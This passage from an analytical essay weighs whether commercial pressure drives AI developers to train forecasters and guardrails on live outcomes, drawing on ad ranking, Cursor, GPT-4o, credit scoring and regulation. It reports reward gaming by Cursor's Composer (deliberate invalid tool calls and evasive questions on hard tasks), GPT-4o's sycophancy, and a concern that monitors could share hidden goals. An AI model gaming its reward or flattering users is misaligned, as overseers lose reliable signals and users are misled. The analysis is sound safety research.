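This is a forecast about customers, and LawZero has no sales to support it. The interview also contains some evidence against it. Wiblin said that Anthropic had tried other models as monitors for its Mythos model but chose Mythos itself because it was more capable. Bengio objected that such a monitor might share the hidden goals of the system it was watching. But if Wiblin's description is right, even a buyer with a strong interest in safety chose a more capable monitor over a more independent one. A buyer with the same priorities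 would probably choose a guardrail trained on live outcomes if it caught noticeably more attacks.

Bengio said a Scientist AI could absorb new data between training runs by using the methods other developers are creating for continual learning, in which a system keeps learning after release. LawZero would have to choose among these methods carefully, because one that trained the Predictor on users' reactions to its answers would break the rule against rewarding it for the consequences of those answers.

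### Advertising and recommendation

Online advertising is the best evidence that commercial pressure can lead to live training. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) explains that click prediction is central to the business because advertisers pay only for measurable responses such as clicks. Most clicks come soon after the ad appears, and the platform can record them at almost no cost.

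Click models predict outcomes, so they are closer to oracles than systems that seek users' approval are. They also learn from outcome gradients. A model estimates how likely a user is to click on each ad, the platform uses the estimates to decide which ads to show, and training then adjusts the weights to fit what the user did. The user could click only on ads the platform had shown.

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes how ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, shortened this loop to minutes. The company's software matches each recommendation with the user's response, trains on the result and regularly copies the changed weights to the live model. To test the value of speed, the researchers took a public dataset covering a week of ad clicks, trained a model on the first five days and simulated live use on the last two. Without updates, the model's AUC, the same ranking measure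 as the AUROC of hospital scores, was about 79.4%. It was 79.66% with updates every five hours, 79.78% with hourly updates and 79.80% with updates every half hour, so the slowest schedule produced about two-thirds of the improvement. The gain was much larger in a live test on one of ByteDance's own ad models, where online training improved AUC by 14–18% on each of seven days.

Even small gains in accuracy are valuable for large recommendation systems. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen et al., 2025) cites industry studies in which a 0.1% drop in accuracy could cost millions in revenue and update delays of more than five minutes measurably reduced user engagement. The paper's own system, developed with ByteDance, trains its model on the computers that serve the recommendations. It was 0.04–0.24% more accurate than the best existing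 methods of sending partial updates.

Models that predict ad clicks need new weights even when their inputs are current. Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *X-split Argus*, tested one for up to four days after its training data ended, keeping its weights fixed but updating its records of each user's actions. The model's full advantage over the existing system was a 0.81% reduction in prediction error. That advantage shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day, and at that rate it would disappear in about 16 days. The company now fine-tunes the model every day. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) reports that a six-month-old model for search ads lost 3.40 points of its gain, and that regular retraining mattered much more than refreshing users' stored histories.

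These results are good evidence that buyers in advertising pay for fresh weights as well as fresh inputs. But the results only compare newer training data with older data, so they don't show that the data must come from ads the model chose. A platform could place a few ads at random and learn only from those, much as a counterfactual oracle learns only from unread answers. The system that Ploshkin and colleagues describe handles roughly 100,000 requests a second. Placing ads at random in 0.1% of them would produce about 8.6 million examples a day, although those ads would earn less and get few clicks.

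The platform would also have to change how it chooses between models. Ploshkin and colleagues compared the new model with the old one on live traffic, mainly by the value of the sales and other actions each brought advertisers. The new model raised this value by 4.65% and the number of clicks by 2.96%. Choosing between models by the effects of their outputs would favour those that change what users do, even if every training example came from a randomly placed ad.

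Some platforms train models to do more than predict clicks. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) describes a system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that serves over 400 million users and learns continually from their activity. Part of its training rewards it for the estimated value of the ads it selects. *TAGR* (2026) describes a similar system for Kuaishou's live-stream ads, in which a second model rewards the recommender for expected engagement and commercial value. These systems are trained to produce a response as well as predict it, so they are better evidence about commercial agents than about oracles.

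Other recommenders learn more slowly. *TGR* (2026) describes one that updates its stored information about users daily but retrains less often, for example weekly. *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (2025) describes models at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, that learn each week from recently completed experiments. Because those experiments have control groups, the models can learn what users do without the treatment under test, as a hospital can from a holdout set. Even in this industry, companies can evidently survive without updating their models by the minute, although a slow schedule doesn't in itself keep a recommender's effects out of its training data.

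### Coding tools that learn from their users

Cursor, an AI coding tool, has applied live training to language models. Its Tab feature suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they trained it on which suggestions people accepted. In a simplified version of their method, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is

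0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The training method reinforces the current model's successful choices, so it needs data from that model, not an earlier one. So that it had this data, Cursor released new versions throughout the day. Releasing each version and collecting the responses took 1.5 to 2 hours.

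The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If programmers used the tool as often as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all of the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted ones.

Cursor later used live training for Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could release an improved version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the model's edits stayed in the users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. They used live responses because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. A newspaper's readers are also much harder to simulate than a computer.

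Composer also learned to avoid bad scores. At first, training discarded any attempt in which the model made an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid calls as failures and the second by changing the reward. A forecasting service that received no score when it declined to answer might similarly learn to avoid the banks that were hardest to predict.

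Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users notice when a model doesn't help them. This is plausible for code that doesn't work, but less reassuring for a self-fulfilling forecast, which looks like a success to the people who rely on it.

Both Cursor models are trained to win approval, so they are weaker evidence about oracles than click models are. Tab is a partial exception because it predicts what the programmer will do next, and accepting a suggestion makes the prediction come true. Cursor's experience also gives only limited support to the premise that developers who refuse live training lose to those who use it. Jackson and colleagues wrote that most other language model providers trained on fixed datasets or used paid labellers, and released new models only every few months. Those providers, which included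 Cursor's largest competitors, stayed in business.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, in a way that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

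Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive user response. It began the release on 24 April and started restoring the previous version four days later.

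GPT-4o was trained to win users' approval rather than to predict outcomes. A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer, whereas a forecast that a bank will survive until Friday can be checked against what happens. LawZero argues that sycophancy comes from training assistants to please, and its Predictor gets no such training. GPT-4o's sycophancy therefore reveals little about whether an oracle rewarded for accuracy would steer events.

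The episode is better evidence about how companies decide. OpenAI gave users' reactions more weight in training, then relied on other users' reactions when it overruled its own testers. People noticed the mistake within days because they could see the flattery in their own conversations. But if depositors read a forecast of a bank run and caused the run by reacting to it, they would see only that the forecast had been correct.

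### Models that stay the same for years

Credit scoring is a long-standing business in which buyers accept old weights. The US company FICO released FICO Score 8 in 2009, and lenders still used it widely more than fifteen years later, although newer versions were available. The formula is a frozen predictor, but it uses each borrower's current record, so a missed payment can lower a score within weeks.

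Banks have good reasons to keep using an old version of the FICO credit score. A bank that has set its lending limits using one version has to test those limits again before it switches to another. It also has to explain its decisions to customers and regulators, which is easier with a stable formula. But FICO has few large competitors, so its success doesn't show that a frozen score would survive in a more competitive market.

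Several leading Metaculus bots apparently did well without training on the outcomes of their own published forecasts, so forecasting may turn out to be more like credit scoring than advertising.

### Rules for medical software and high-risk AI

In medicine, regulation limits how quickly developers can change a model. The early AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised typically had locked algorithms, which always give the same answer for the same input. Manufacturers normally had to apply again to make a significant change.

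A 2022 law created another option, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device. It describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make and how it will carry out and test each one, and it assesses the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

Such a plan could still allow feedback, because the FDA could authorise a manufacturer to retrain its model on patients whose treatment the model had already influenced. But the agency's guidance asks manufacturers to describe their data and retraining procedures, so a reviewer can find out where the new outcomes will come from. The requirement also applies to every manufacturer of such devices, which reduces the risk that a cautious one will lose sales to a rival that retrains every night.

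Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs, and take suitable measures against any loops that remain. The high-risk category includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or prioritise emergency patients, as well as many AI medical devices. It does not include ordinary ad ranking or a newspaper's forecasts about banks.

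The wording fits self-fulfilling forecasts poorly. If a forecast of a 98% chance of a bank run causes the run, the forecast turns out to be accurate, and its developer could argue that it was never biased. A service that trains a new version offline once a year might also fall outside the rule, because no single version keeps learning after release.

Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Article 15 did not bind developers before August 2026 on either timetable, so it can't explain why some of them avoided live training before then.

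### Memory and continual learning

By 2026, developers of general-purpose models had made systems that adapt after release, but mostly without changing their weights. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) says that memory features, which let a chatbot store notes from one conversation and consult them in another, are already in wide use. It also says that researchers are actively working on methods that change a model's weights in response to its experiences after release. Cursor's frequent updates fall between these two approaches, because the company trains on live responses but tests each new version before releasing it.

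Memory can create a feedback loop even when the weights are frozen. Suppose the newspaper's service saves a note whenever one of its forecasts comes true, and reads its notes before making the next forecast. It may learn from these notes that weak banks usually fail after it publishes a forecast above 90%. If software then keeps only the notes that improve the service's live scores, it may keep those that help the service make its forecasts come true. The newspaper could prevent this by allowing the service to store notes only about unread answers, or about banks it has never covered.

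Adaptation also makes safety testing less informative. Developers usually test the version they are about to release and assume that the results will apply to the system people use. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that two copies of a system that learns can develop differently because they have different users. Retesting a system after every change would be ideal, but they consider this infeasible when changes are frequent and specific to each user. Monitors can also become outdated if developers designed them to recognise the problems of the version first released.

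Frequent releases cause a similar difficulty. If a company releases a new version every five hours, it will have released about 67 more by the time a two-week outside assessment ends. Cursor runs automated tests on each new version of Composer, which can catch known problems quickly. But OpenAI's tests missed sycophancy in a single fixed version of GPT-4o because none of them measured it, so running them more often would not have helped.

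Pacchiardi and colleagues propose running systems through many simulated histories before release and monitoring how they change afterwards. The newspaper could give copies of its service several years of invented forecasts and bank runs, then check whether their later forecasts moved towards values that came true only because people read them. This would require a good simulation of readers, the part Jackson and colleagues found hardest to provide for programmers.

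### When the pressure is likely to win

Developers have the strongest commercial reason to train on live outcomes when those outcomes arrive quickly and cost little to collect. The result also has to be noticeably more accurate to customers than what a developer could achieve with unread answers or other clean data. A developer has less reason to hold back if the harm falls on people who are not its customers and no law prohibits the practice or makes the developer pay for the damage. Advertising comes close to meeting all these conditions, which may explain why live training is so common there.

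| Condition | Market forecaster | Hospital risk score | Guardrail for AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, cheap outcomes | Yes, prices change within seconds | Varies from hours for sepsis to a year for emergency admissions | Not for blocked actions, though complaints arrive at once |
| Large gain in accuracy | Unknown, but even a small one could be valuable | Probably modest | Possibly large when attackers change methods |
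| Harm to third parties | Yes, to depositors and other investors | Mostly to the hospital's own patients | Often, to people affected by the agent |
| No rule or liability | Largely, if the forecast comes true | No, device rules and negligence claims may apply | Largely, outside regulated uses |

Of the three, a market forecaster is the most likely to be pushed into training on live outcomes. Newer weights added little to stock-return forecasts in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, but a trader may pay a great deal for a very small advantage. Laws against market manipulation mainly target false or misleading information, so they would be hard to apply to a forecast that came true. A service that makes thousands of forecasts a day could withhold a few and train on those outcomes instead. But its customers can't see how it trains its model, so they have no reason to reward it for withholding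 any. An independent audit would let them check, though they might still prefer the more accurate service.

Hospitals are under much less competitive pressure. Patients rarely choose a hospital for its risk score, and a hospital whose score fails is likely to face complaints from its own patients' families. The score can still enter a feedback loop without pressure from rivals, because last year's patient records are the easiest data for an engineer to use in an annual update. A rule requiring developers to account for earlier treatment would be more useful here than one limiting how often they can retrain.

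The fastest feedback on a guardrail comes from users' reactions to its blocks, and it is misleading. An annoyed user can complain about a block or override it immediately. But nobody learns what a blocked action would have done, and harm from an approved action may take months to appear. If the vendor trains on users' reactions, the guardrail will start to favor decisions that please users, as Cursor's models and GPT-4o did. Those cases are therefore more relevant to guardrails than to forecasters.

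Suppose a guardrail blocks 1,000 actions a week, of which 990 are harmless and 10 would let criminals empty a customer's account. Approving all 1,000 would remove every complaint about blocking but allow ten thefts. The vendor could update the guardrail more safely by having experts review a random sample of its decisions and by staging new attacks in a test environment. Both methods cost more than counting complaints. The business that runs the agent bears all the disruption from the 990 mistaken blocks, but it may bear little of the loss from the thefts unless the law makes it compensate the victims.
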